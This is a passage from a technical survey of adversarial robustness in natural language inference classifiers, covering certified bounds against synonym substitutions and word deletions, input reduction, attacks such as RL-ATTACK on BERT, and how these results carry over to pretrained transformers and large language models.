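A different attack alone cannot explain these figures, because a certificate covers every attack that uses the same set of substitutes. But the sets differed, since the certificates of Jia and colleagues cover only substitutes that pass the language model filter, and Dong and colleagues ran PWWS without that filter.

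The filter's effect is large enough to explain gaps of this size. In notes on their code, Jia and colleagues report that the convolutional network's certified accuracy on development reviews is about 66% without the filter and 72.5% with it, although the second figure comes from only 1,000 reviews. No such comparison exists for the decomposable attention model on SNLI.

It is unclear whether the networks also differed. The genetic attack scores that Dong and colleagues list for this defence match the original scores to the decimal for all four networks. Retrained networks would be very unlikely to produce four exact matches, so these scores must come from the original paper or the original networks. The PWWS scores are new, and Dong and colleagues do not say whether they used the original networks or retrained ones. They also handled punctuation and unknown words differently, which could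 have changed the input to the network.

Because the word sets differ, the two results do not contradict each other, but the sources do not establish that this difference caused the whole 4.5-point gap. Certifying the network that PWWS attacked, without the filter, would settle the question. If its certified accuracy were still above 67.9%, one of the calculations would have to be wrong.

### Limiting the number of changes

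Huang and colleagues developed a similar method at the same time in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They tested convolutional networks on film-review sentences and news articles, not on SNLI. Their attacker could replace only a few words with synonyms, or make a few typos, whereas Jia and colleagues' attacker could replace every word.

Separate boxes for each word cannot express such a limit, because they allow all the words to change at once. Huang and colleagues instead treated the whole sentence as one long vector x₀. If p is the vector of a version with one change, and the attacker may make up to δ changes, they used the stretched point

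x₀ + δ(p − x₀).

For each possible single change, the method forms a point by adding δ times the effect of that change to the original sentence's vector x₀, where δ is the maximum number of changes allowed. All the weighted averages of these points and x₀ form a region that contains every permitted version. For example, with δ = 2, if d₁ and d₂ are the effects of two single changes, the sentence with both changes is x₀ + d₁ + d₂, which lies halfway between x₀ + 2d₁ and x₀ + 2d₂. A five-word sentence with two synonyms per word then has 51 permitted versions but only 11 points, including the original. The method passes these 11 points through the first layer, takes the lowest and highest value of each output, and continues with interval bounds from there.

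The table gives results for film-review sentences with up to three changes, few enough that Huang and colleagues could also find the true robust accuracy by trying every version. The attack was HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacements.

| Training | Typing errors, attack | Typing errors, every version | Synonyms, attack | Synonyms, every version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.5% | 10.3% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
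| Data augmentation | 37.8% | 13.7% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 74.9% | 25.8% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Certified | 73.1% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Adversarial training appeared to work best against typing errors, but its score fell by 49 points when every misspelled version of the input was tested. The network had learned to resist the particular attack used in training. The score for certified training did not fall in the same check, although its clean accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training.

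For synonyms, the attack overestimated robust accuracy by at most about two points with any training method. No sentence had more than 5,136 versions with up to three synonym changes, compared with over 1.4 million for typing errors, so the attack had far fewer versions to miss. SNLI hypotheses are also short, so the decomposable attention model's true robust accuracy after data augmentation is plausibly much closer to the 70.8% measured under attack than to the certified 1.4%. But Jia and colleagues let the attacker change every word of the hypothesis, which can produce far more versions, and they do not report an exhaustive check on SNLI.

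## Deleted words and unwarranted confidence

SNLI classifiers often keep their answer when most of a sentence is deleted, and sometimes they become more confident in it. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, cut SNLI hypotheses to an average of 1.5 words without changing a network's predictions. Welbl and colleagues then defined a property that can be proved for a given input: deleting premise words must never raise the probability of the predicted label. They could certify that the decomposable attention model had this property on only 2.83% of the SNLI test pairs after ordinary training, and on 18.36% after certified training. However, a good classifier would sometimes violate the property.

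### Reducing a hypothesis to one or two words

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction. It measures how much a network's prediction depends on each word:

importance of word i = P(ŷ | x) − P(ŷ | x without word i)

Here x is the sentence pair and ŷ is the label the network predicts for it. A word has low importance if deleting it barely lowers the probability of ŷ, and negative importance if deleting it raises that probability. The procedure has three steps:

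1. Compute the importance of every word in the hypothesis.
2. Delete the least important word.
3. Repeat with the shortened hypothesis, and stop before a deletion that would change the predicted label.

Computing each word's importance exactly takes one run of the network per word. Feng and colleagues instead estimated it from the gradient, much as the search for universal triggers does, and report that the estimate selects the same words for deletion. To find even shorter hypotheses, they used beam search, keeping up to five promising candidates at each step instead of one.

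BiMPM, an LSTM-based network, classified 85.71% of the SNLI validation pairs correctly. Given the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street", it correctly answered contradiction with 97.7% confidence. After the procedure deleted every word of the hypothesis except "dancing", BiMPM still answered contradiction, with 70.6% confidence. The two people in the premise are dancing, so the remaining word does not support that answer.

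Reduced hypotheses averaged 1.50 words, compared with about eight in a full SNLI hypothesis. BiMPM's confidence in its answers fell only slightly overall.

The decomposable attention model makes similar errors. Feng and colleagues gave it 50 reduced inputs for each label, and it predicted the same label as BiMPM 81.3% of the time. The search had chosen the remaining words to preserve BiMPM's predictions, so this agreement suggests the two networks learned many of the same associations.

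Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a network for confident answers on real sentences and never includes inputs on which it should be uncertain. Label cues are another likely cause. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, so a network that gives the one-word hypothesis "sleeping" a high probability of contradiction is reproducing a real frequency in the corpus.

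Language models can also give the same answer after evidence is removed. *SELD* (2026) tested this by deleting a key sentence and, separately, a control sentence of equal length. In 63% to 78% of cases, the answer stayed the same in both tests.

### What people could still infer

Feng and colleagues tested whether the reduced hypotheses still supported the network's answers. They took 200 SNLI pairs that BiMPM had labelled correctly, then had one group of crowd workers judge the original pairs and another judge the reduced ones.

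| Correct label | Human accuracy, original | Human accuracy, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| neutral | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| contradiction | 76.2% | 60.6% |

BiMPM classified all of these pairs correctly, before and after the reduction. Human accuracy fell by almost 49 points on entailments but only 16 on contradictions and 3 on neutral pairs.

The table doesn't fully support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the reduced examples lack the information to justify any label. If the remaining words were useless, how often workers chose each label wouldn't depend on which label was correct, and the three accuracies would add up to 100%, but they add up to 141%. Some one-word hypotheses evidently still conflict with their premise, as "sleeping" would with a premise about people dancing.

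The neutral pairs are also weak evidence of a fault. A hypothesis of one vague word neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it, so "neutral" is arguably the right answer to the reduced pair. The entailment pairs are the clearest failures, because the network still predicted entailment when most people could no longer reach that answer.

In a second test, workers compared each reduced hypothesis with a version of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the reduced hypothesis 42% to 51% of the time, depending on the label. The words that were enough for the network looked no more meaningful to people than a random selection.

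### Two opposite remedies

Feng and colleagues tried to make the network uncertain about reduced inputs. They ran input reduction on the training examples, collected the results in a set X̃, and trained the network further to maximise

Σ log P(y | x) + λ Σ H(P(· | x̃)).

The first sum runs over ordinary training pairs and the second over the reduced pairs x̃ in X̃. H is the entropy of the three label probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal, and λ is the weight on the second sum.

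Accuracy on ordinary pairs barely changed, at 85.72%. The average reduced hypothesis grew from 1.50 words to 2.20. In the dancing example, the search now stopped at "two man dancing", which retains the word that conflicts with the premise. Training on inputs shortened at random to the same lengths did not have this effect, so the effect depends on the particular reductions that exploit the network.

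The improvement is small, and a hypothesis of 2.2 words is still far too short for most judgements. Human accuracy on the new reductions was 4.7 points higher for entailment and 3.3 points higher for contradiction, but 2.2 points lower for neutral. Each figure is based on at most 200 examples, so chance could account for differences of this size.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, recommend nearly the reverse, which is to add a shortened copy of every training input, with between 5% and 50% of the words left and the original label unchanged. They point out that shortened inputs differ from anything in ordinary training data. A network's response to them therefore depends partly on its random starting values and other accidents of training, and may reveal little about how it uses complete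 sentences. Across six datasets, including SNLI, adding the shortened copies lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

Hase and colleagues study explanations that rank words by their effect on the prediction, and they need the network to treat shortened inputs as familiar text. Feng and colleagues instead want the network's confidence to fall when the evidence is gone. Training a network to answer "entailment" from a twentieth of the words would probably make under-sensitivity worse.

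Hase and colleagues' objection only partly applies to the basic decomposable attention model. Deleting words often makes a sentence ungrammatical, but the model ignores word order, so most of these grammatical errors don't affect its output. Its sums become smaller when there are fewer words to compare, however, so a very short premise can still produce values unlike those in training.

### A property that a proof can check

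Input reduction finds examples of the fault, but it cannot show that a pair is free of it, because the search tries only some of the possible deletions. Welbl and colleagues wanted a guarantee and therefore needed an exact requirement. For a pair x with the predicted label ŷ, the requirement is

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ made by deleting words from x.

Deleting words must not raise the model's confidence. This requirement covers deletions from either sentence, but in their main experiments Welbl and colleagues deleted words only from the premise.

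They deliberately chose a weak requirement. A stricter one would be that confidence must fall with every deletion, but deleting a word such as "the" should often make no difference. The decomposable attention model still rarely met the weaker requirement. For 20% of the SNLI test pairs, beam search could delete at least 78% of the premise words (11 words of a 14-word premise, for example) while the model's confidence rose or stayed the same.

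The way the model combines words may contribute to this. Attention weights always sum to 1, so when a hypothesis word's best match is deleted from the premise, the remaining premise words share all the weight. Deletion can also remove a comparison that counted against the predicted label. For example, "little" in the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" has no counterpart in the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy". Deleting it could raise the entailment score if the network had learned to treat unmatched words as slight evidence against entailment. Welbl and colleagues did not test either explanation.

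*CERT-ED* (2024) and Huang, Marchant and colleagues' *AdaptDel* (2025) seek guarantees that a prediction will stay the same when a text is edited, including by inserting, deleting or replacing words. This is nearly the opposite of the aim of Welbl and colleagues, whose certificates guarantee that confidence will not increase when words are deleted. A network can satisfy both requirements by keeping its answer with less confidence.

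### The effect of one deletion

For a single deleted word, the new output can be calculated exactly. The scores eᵢⱼ between the remaining words stay the same, because the network F processes each word separately. Only the attention weights need adjusting. Let uᵢⱼ be the weight of premise word i for hypothesis word j. If premise word r goes, the weight of each remaining word becomes

ūᵢⱼ = uᵢⱼ / (1 − uᵣⱼ).

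Suppose a hypothesis word has attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three words of a premise. If the first premise word is deleted, the remaining weights total 0.5, so they become 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. They keep their ratio of 3 to 2 and again sum to 1.

The new weights change the hypothesis word's aligned vector αⱼ, which is the weighted average of the premise vectors. If one number in the three premise vectors has the values 2, 4 and 7, the average changes as follows:

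| Deleted premise word | Remaining weights | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 3.60 |
| first | 0.6, 0.4 | 5.20 |
| second | 0.714, 0.286 | 3.43 |
| third | 0.625, 0.375 | 2.75 |

The premise side is simpler. Each remaining premise word is compared with the same average of hypothesis words as before, because the hypothesis has not changed. The sum of the premise comparisons, v₁, loses only the term for the deleted word. If the three terms are 3, 1 and 4 in one position, deleting the first word lowers v₁ in that position from 8 to 5.

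### From one deletion to all of them

To cover a single deletion at *any* position, Welbl and colleagues calculate each case and take the lowest and highest results. In the example, the aligned value lies between 2.75 and 5.20, and the number in v₁ lies between 8 − 4 = 4 and 8 − 1 = 7. They then use interval arithmetic, as in the synonym proofs, to carry these ranges through the rest of the network.

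If any number of words can be deleted, a 14-word premise has over 16,000 versions, so calculating every case is too slow. Two observations make it unnecessary to calculate them all.

The aligned value is a weighted average of the remaining premise words' values, with positive weights that sum to 1. Whichever words are deleted, it must therefore lie between the smallest and largest premise values, here 2 and 7. Both extremes can occur, because deleting all words but one gives that word the entire weight. This shortcut also avoids a weakness of the synonym proof, which bounds each attention weight separately and can include combinations that do not sum to 1.

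The other observation concerns v₁. The network G in Welbl and colleagues' version outputs only positive numbers, so v₁ shrinks with every deletion. Write gᵣ for the comparison vector of premise word r. The sum is smallest when only the word with the smallest value remains, and largest when only that word has gone:

min gᵣ ≤ v̄₁ ≤ v₁ − min gᵣ,

where v̄₁ is the sum after the deletions and the minimum applies to each number in the vector separately. With terms of 3, 1 and 4, the range is [1, 7].

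Each limit is exact for a single number, but the limits are loose in combination. The lower limit in one position may require a premise reduced to "boy", while the upper limit in another may require the full premise without "toy". No single deletion produces both limits, but the calculation allows them to occur together. The ranges are also very wide. If each word in a 14-word premise contributes 1, the sum can be anywhere from 1 to 13.

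The last step of the proof is to calculate the highest probability that the predicted label could reach, using the upper limit of its score and the lower limits of the other two. Suppose the scores for the unaltered pair are 2.5 for entailment and 0 for each of the other labels. The probability of entailment is e²·⁵ / (e²·⁵ + 2) = 0.86. If the entailment score is at most 2 after deletions and the other scores are at least 0, the probability is at most e² / (e² + 2) = 0.79. This is below 0.86, so the property holds for this pair. The pair counts towards certified accuracy if entailment is also the correct label.

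### Six ways of training

Welbl and colleagues compared six training methods on SNLI and MultiNLI:

- Ordinary training makes no use of deletions.
- Data augmentation deletes random words and penalises the network in proportion to any rise in confidence.
- Random adversarial training tries 512 random deletions for each example and trains on the one that raises confidence most.
- Beam-search adversarial training looks for the worst deletion systematically, keeping ten candidates at each step.
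- Entropy training follows Feng and colleagues' idea of encouraging less certain predictions.
- Certified training uses the proven limit in place of any particular deletion.

The last method minimises

ordinary loss + λ × max(0, upper limit on P(y | x′) − P(y | x)),

where y is the correct label and x′ stands for all reduced versions of x. The added term is zero when the property has been proven for the correct label. As in the synonym experiments, the team widened the ranges gradually. They also raised the permitted number of deleted words step by step, from 1 to 48.

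In the table, "search" is the share of pairs that the network labelled correctly and for which beam search found no rise in confidence. The true share lies between certified accuracy and this figure.

| Training | SNLI clean | SNLI certified | SNLI search | MultiNLI clean | MultiNLI certified | MultiNLI search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22% | 2.83% | 3.36% | 60.00% | 7.77% | 8.77% |
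| Data augmentation | 76.37% | 5.09% | 6.27% | 62.02% | 1.93% | 4.26% |
| Adversarial, random | 76.89% | 1.79% | 4.16% | 61.89% | 2.60% | 5.04% |
| Adversarial, beam search | 76.09% | 5.48% | 23.76% | 58.74% | 0.45% | 7.44% |
| Entropy | 77.32% | 5.82% | 6.28% | 60.74% | 8.83% | 9.47% |
| Certified | 75.51% | 18.36% | 19.26% | 44.95% | 17.44% | 19.07% |

On SNLI, certified training raised certified accuracy more than sixfold and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.7 points. About 1,800 of the 9,824 test pairs received a certificate. Most of the others failed because deleting words did raise the network's confidence, not because the bounds were loose. The network answered 75.51% of the test pairs correctly. The search found a deletion that raised its confidence for most of these, leaving 19.26% of the test pairs for which it found none.

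Certified training reduced clean accuracy much more on MultiNLI, by 15 points to 44.95%, where guessing among the three labels would score about a third. The ordinary network's 60% is also low, as McCoy and colleagues' version of the model scored 72.4% there. Welbl and colleagues chose all their settings for certified accuracy, which probably explains much of that gap.

Random deletions helped little on SNLI and hurt on MultiNLI, where data augmentation lowered certified accuracy from 7.77% to 1.93%. MultiNLI premises are 6.2 tokens longer on average, and each additional word doubles the number of possible deletions. The average premise therefore has roughly 70 times as many reduced versions, so a random sample covers a smaller share of them.

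Entropy training was the only other method that raised certified accuracy on both corpora, and it did not lower clean accuracy. The gains were small, at 3 points on SNLI and 1 on MultiNLI.

### Proof, search and exhaustive checking

Beam-search adversarial training has the widest gap in the SNLI results between certified accuracy (5.48%) and the share of pairs that passed the search (23.76%). That share is higher than after certified training. Either the search missed many harmful deletions or the proof failed on many pairs that satisfy the property.

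Welbl and colleagues settled the question for SNLI inputs of up to 12 tokens by checking every version of each input, at most 2¹² = 4,096. The table gives the share of these inputs that the network labelled correctly and that passed each test.

| Training | Passed beam search | Passed every deletion | Proven by the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.37% | 5.13% | 4.34% |
| Data augmentation | 8.78% | 8.59% | 6.48% |
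| Adversarial, random | 7.03% | 6.88% | 1.87% |
| Adversarial, beam search | 32.14% | 31.90% | 5.13% |
| Entropy | 9.28% | 8.90% | 8.35% |
| Certified | 20.94% | 20.68% | 19.29% |

The bounds were too loose to show how often the network satisfied the property after beam-search adversarial training. It did so on 31.90% of the short inputs, but the bounds could prove it for only 5.13%. After certified training, the network satisfied the property on 20.68% of them, and the bounds proved it for 19.29%. Ranking the two networks by certified accuracy would therefore put the one with certified training first, even though it satisfied the property on fewer inputs.

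The difference comes from the training objectives. Adversarial training doesn't try to keep the calculated ranges narrow. Certified training narrows them by also penalising rises in confidence that no real deletion could cause. One drawback is that the model becomes less robust to actual deletions.

Beam search was accurate on short inputs, where it overestimated the true share by less than half a percentage point for every method. Its accuracy is harder to judge on the full test set. For a 14-word premise, beam search runs the network about 140 times by Welbl and colleagues' formula, fewer than once for every hundred possible versions. The adversarially trained network was also trained against the same search, which can make the results misleading. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with typing errors, adversarial training looked best until they checked every version. On SNLI as a whole,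 the adversarially trained network satisfies the property on between 5.48% and 23.76% of the pairs, and the certified one on between 18.36% and 19.26%.

A certificate is much cheaper to compute than the alternatives. Welbl and colleagues timed each method on 300 SNLI pairs with one graphics processor:

| Method | Time | Runs of the network per pair, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 2 seconds | 1 |
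| Interval bounds | 3 seconds | 2 |
| Beam search | 505 seconds | beam width × length |
| Exhaustive check, limited to 200,000 versions | 45,674 seconds | 200,000 |

The exhaustive check took nearly 13 hours, about 15,000 times as long as the bounds, even though it stopped as soon as it found a violation. At the same speeds, checking the entire SNLI test set would take under two minutes with the bounds and more than two weeks with the exhaustive check.

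### Should confidence never rise?

The property has some support from logic. In *An extended model of natural logic*, MacCartney and Manning explain that deleting a modifier usually preserves truth. A red car is a car, so "A red car stopped" entails "A car stopped". The longer premise therefore entails or rules out everything that the shorter one does, so deleting the modifier should not make an entailment or a contradiction more certain.

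However, it would be wrong to require confidence to *fall* whenever a word is deleted. In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that adjectives do not always narrow the meaning of a noun. For example, deleting "little" from "little baby" removes hardly any information. Welbl and colleagues' weaker requirement allows for such cases.

MacCartney and Manning also list words whose deletion does more than weaken a sentence. Deleting "not" reverses the meaning. Deleting "former" or "alleged" can make a sentence false, because a former student is no longer a student and an alleged spy may not be a spy. After words like "no", shortening a phrase makes the claim stronger, since "No cars stopped" rules out more than "No red cars stopped".

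Hedges are a counterexample. If the premise is "A man is apparently sleeping" and the hypothesis is "A man is asleep", deleting "apparently" should raise confidence in entailment. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge this exception, giving "somewhat" as an example, but say such words are very rare in the two corpora. That is plausible for SNLI, whose captions mostly describe what is visible.

Deleting irrelevant words may be a more common exception. A premise might describe a boy in blue holding a toy next to a man in red holding a phone. If the hypothesis is about the boy, a classifier that sometimes matches the wrong words could confuse him with the man, so higher confidence is justified once the words about the man are deleted.

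Neutral pairs, which make up a third of SNLI, pose a bigger problem. Removing information from a premise generally makes it clearer that the premise doesn't settle the hypothesis. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume and the hypothesis says she is happy. The gold label is neutral, but one person chose entailment, presumably because of the smile. Deleting "smiling" removes the best reason to choose entailment, so confidence in neutral should rise, which violates the property. Welbl and colleagues do not report results by label, so it is unclear how many of the violations are of this kind.

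The property also counts any increase in confidence as a failure, whether from 86.4% to 86.5% or to 99%. With thousands of possible deletions per premise, at least one slight increase is likely even in a sensible network. The low certified accuracy after ordinary training is therefore weaker evidence of a serious fault than the finding that a fifth of the pairs can lose 78% of their premise words.

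A classifier can even satisfy the property by ignoring the premise, because deleting premise words then never raises its confidence. Gururangan and colleagues' fastText classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly without the premise, and all of those pairs would count towards certified accuracy. That is more than three times the best result in the table, although the classifier is completely under-sensitive to the premise. The certified network did not ignore the premise entirely, because its confidence would then have stayed constant and nearly all its correct answers would have satisfied the property. But a certified accuracy of 18.36% doesn't show that it relies on the premise more than the ordinary network does. If the property also applied to hypothesis deletions, a classifier could no longer satisfy it just by ignoring the premise.

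### Changing the meaning instead of deleting words

Another way to test under-sensitivity is to replace words so that the correct answer changes. The sentences stay closer to ordinary language, and an unchanged answer is then wrong. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues applied this test to programs that answer questions about a text. They searched for changes to a question's meaning that left a program's answer the same but raised the probability it gave that answer.

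Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, used such a test on MultiNLI to find out whether training against over-sensitivity makes under-sensitivity worse. One attack replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the answer changed. The other replaced a single word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. Chen, Ji and Evans left out neutral pairs because replacing a word with its opposite may not change their label. They trained BERT and RoBERTa against over-sensitivity by exposing them to random synonym substitutions.

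| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Opposite-word attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, synonym training | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, synonym training | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced training | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

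Synonym training made both networks much less over-sensitive but more under-sensitive, by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Clean accuracy changed too little to reveal the increase. The balanced version trains a network to represent a sentence similarly to its synonym version and differently from its opposite-word version. It reduced both over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity, but lost much of the protection against synonyms.

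Some of the opposite-word successes are not errors. Chen and colleagues note that replacing "great" with "bad" in a remark about the weather need not change the label if the hypothesis depends on another part of the sentence. This affects every row, so it is unlikely to explain why synonym training made the score worse.

Nobody has reported running a synonym attack on the decomposable attention model that Welbl and colleagues trained against deletions, or deleting premise words from the inputs of the one that Jia and colleagues certified against synonym substitutions.

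## What carries over to pretrained transformers and large language models

Larger models share only some of the decomposable attention model's weaknesses. Pretrained transformers, which stack many attention layers, score about 92% on SNLI, and large language models handle word order far better than that smaller model does. But an attacker who may replace any word can still reduce a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2%. Interval bounds are too loose for networks this deep, and the methods used instead provide a different kind of guarantee. Large language models also seem to benefit from label cues, though the best evidence comes from MultiNLI, not SNLI.

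### Clean accuracy and disputed labels

*Atomic-SNLI* compares four pretrained networks, all trained further on SNLI and MultiNLI. DeBERTa-v3-base labelled 92.38% of the SNLI test pairs correctly. MiniLM, which has only six layers, reached 91.37%.

A large language model can do the task without any such training. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) put eight labelled SNLI pairs into the prompt and asked for the label of a new pair. They did this with four random selections of examples, testing each on up to 500 pairs. They also tried a longer prompt in which the model had to argue for each of the three labels before choosing one. The table includes results on HANS, the test built to defeat shortcuts based on word overlap.

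| Model | SNLI, examples only | SNLI, with arguments | HANS, examples only | HANS, with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.95% | 90.25% | 88.05% | 88.85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.80% | 82.70% | 86.85% | 88.40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.15% | 84.00% | 73.05% | 85.40% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 85.45% | 80.45% | 80.95% | 84.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 59.55% | 66.10% | 74.65% | 81.65% |

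These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may score higher. With eight examples, GPT-4o scored higher than the decomposable attention model, which reached 86.3% with 549,367 training examples.

Scores changed more on HANS. The decomposable attention model answered "entailment" almost every time, which scores about 50%. All five language models did much better, so they do use word order. They still scored below the 97% that McCoy and colleagues measured for linguists.

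Arguing for every label helped on HANS but hurt four of the five models on SNLI. Honda and Oka suggest that a model does best on SNLI by following the patterns in its examples, and that ambiguous labels may contribute to the drop in performance. A careful argument can lead to a defensible answer that differs from the annotators' choice.

Disputed labels also limit what a high score shows. Glockner and colleagues put human accuracy on the SNLI test set at 87.7%, so DeBERTa's predictions match the gold labels more often than a person's do. It has probably learned both inference and the annotators' conventions, such as how much a caption may imply.

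Madaan and colleagues used about 1,500 SNLI pairs, each labeled by 100 people. The majority label differed from SNLI's on 25% of them. These pairs are much harder than the corpus as a whole, so the figure does not apply to all of SNLI. But even if people confirmed every other label, the roughly 375 pairs in disagreement would make up nearly 4% of a test set the size of SNLI's. On the difficult pairs, Llama 3.1 405B scored 64.60% against the original labels and 67.31% against the majority labels, while Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 60.44% to 58.52%. Changing the labels can therefore change a score by more than the one point that separates MiniLM from DeBERTa.

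High accuracy doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. A premise entails a hypothesis with two claims only if it entails both. *Atomic-SNLI* split the hypotheses into single claims, had DeBERTa judge each one, and combined the answers using rules like this one. Accuracy fell from 92.38% to 91.65%, a net loss of about 72 pairs. Only 1,057 of the 9,824 hypotheses contain more than one claim, so if the others were unaffected, accuracy on these fell by about seven points.

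### Retraining on generated mistakes

Robust training usually lowered the small network's clean accuracy. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, report the opposite for RoBERTa-base, whose SNLI accuracy rose from 88.48% to 92.60%. Their method repeats these steps:

1. A language model writes new hypotheses for a given premise and label, guided by similar training pairs.
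2. The classifier labels them, and the method keeps only those it gets wrong.
3. Three other language models check each label. A pair survives only if all three agree with the intended label.
4. The method groups the surviving pairs by type of error, and a small network learns which groups are most useful for retraining.
5. The classifier trains on a mixture of original and selected pairs.

Synonym training teaches a network to ignore certain changes, even when they affect the correct label. New pairs with checked labels do not teach this mistake, which may explain why accuracy rose here.

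However, the starting score is low compared with the six-layer MiniLM's 91.37%, so better ordinary training might also have produced part of the gain. Skipping the label check still gave 91.68%, so the check and the selection that follows it added less than a percentage point. Kazoom and colleagues call the result robustness, but they measured accuracy on standard test sets and report no test with synonyms or deleted words, so the 92.60% cannot be compared with the small network's accuracies under attack.

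### Attacks on BERT

Synonym attacks still work on BERT. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked a BERT classifier for film reviews with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones and filters the results for grammar and meaning. The attack cut accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. Like the MultiNLI results of Chen, Ji and Evans, this shows that pretraining does not remove over-sensitivity.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, trained an attacker to exploit one particular classifier. The attacker is itself a BERT network, which proposes a replacement for a hidden word. During training it replaces words at random positions and receives a reward equal to the drop in the target's confidence:

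reward = P(y | x) − P(y | x′)

Here x is the original pair, x′ is the altered pair, and y is the correct label. Training makes high-reward replacements more likely. It adjusts only about 0.6 million of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters. It requires the target's label probabilities but not its gradients.

The attack on a new pair then has three steps:

1. Delete each word of the hypothesis in turn and measure how far the target's confidence falls.
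2. Choose the three words whose deletion lowers it most.
3. Try up to 40 replacements for each of these words, keep the most harmful ones, and stop when the predicted label changes.

The table gives results for a BERT classifier on SNLI. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the text before and after the attack into two vectors, and similarity is the cosine similarity between them.

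| Attack | Runs of the classifier | Tokens changed | Similarity | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-ATTACK | 13 | 5.1% | 0.65 | 2.03% |
| The same attacker without training | 18 | 6.0% | 0.60 | 5.73% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 16 | 12.4% | 0.40 | 5.73% |
| TextFooler | 60 | 18.5% | 0.45 | 4.00% |
| HQA-Attack | 1,000 | 15.9% | 0.54 | 1.30% |

HQA-Attack has a harder task because it receives only the predicted label, not the probabilities. The run counts exclude the runs needed to train the attacker. The percentage of changed tokens must be calculated over both sentences together, since changing one token in an eight-token hypothesis would already be 12.5%. In an average SNLI pair, 5.1% is about one token.

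The attack does most of its damage without training, since the untrained attacker already reduced accuracy to 5.73%. The attack's permissive rules probably matter more than its training. Jia and colleagues' attacker had to pick from a fixed, filtered list of neighbours for each word, while RL-ATTACK can use any of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary, including fragments of words. Chen and colleagues also switched off the method's optional reward for similarity in these experiments, and they acknowledge that nothing keeps the sentences grammatical. In one MultiNLI example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter g, and BERT's answer changed from entailment, at 92% confidence, to neutral, at 58%.

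That example clearly shows over-sensitivity, since a reader would take "peopleg" for a typing error. Other permitted changes alter the meaning. If the premise describes a man sleeping, an attacker could change "A man is asleep" to "A man is awake", and a classifier that correctly switched to contradiction would be counted as having failed. Most entailed hypotheses can be changed by one word so that the right answer is different. Even a perfect classifier could therefore score close to zero on entailments if the attacker searched the whole vocabulary. Requiring a high similarity score does little to prevent this, because changing one word leaves most of a sentence intact.

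Chen and colleagues report no human check of the altered labels and no clean accuracy for the SNLI classifier. The 2.03% figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for this very large perturbation set. It cannot show that BERT is less robust than the decomposable attention model, because that model's 40.3% comes from a much narrower set of perturbations.

### Why interval bounds fail in deep networks

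Interval bound propagation treats numbers that move together as if they were independent, and the error compounds from layer to layer. In the earlier example of sum and difference layers, the calculated ranges became twice as loose every two layers. At that rate they would be 16 times too wide after eight layers, the depth of the basic decomposable attention model. The standard BERT network has twelve blocks, each with at least four weighted layers in a row. After 48 layers, the ranges would be about 17 million (2²⁴) times too wide. Real layers have other weights, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a method that works on a shallow network can become useless on a deep one, where the ranges for the three label scores then overlap for almost any input.

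BERT also lacks a helpful feature of the decomposable attention model, which still computes F(aᵢ) exactly for every premise word when an attacker changes only the hypothesis. BERT reads both sentences as one sequence, and each attention layer mixes information from every position. After the first layer, the premise vectors vary too, so every later attention score is a dot product of two uncertain vectors.

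Another obstacle is that BERT splits rare words into pieces. Ye and colleagues point out that the interval methods for synonyms need a vector for each whole word, which makes them unsuitable for networks that split words. If a word has one piece and its synonym has two, the positions in the two sentences no longer line up, and there is no obvious way to draw a box around the vectors.

Certified training kept the ranges narrow in the small network, but in Welbl and colleagues' experiments even that network lost much of its clean accuracy on MultiNLI's longer inputs.

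### Linear bounds for transformers

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bound each number in a network between two linear functions of the input, instead of two constants, to keep track of how the numbers depend on one another. In the example above, the first layer outputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Adding these expressions gives 2x₁, so the calculated range stays at its true width.

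Attention requires products of two varying numbers. If x lies in [ℓₓ, uₓ] and y in [ℓ_y, u_y], the bounds are

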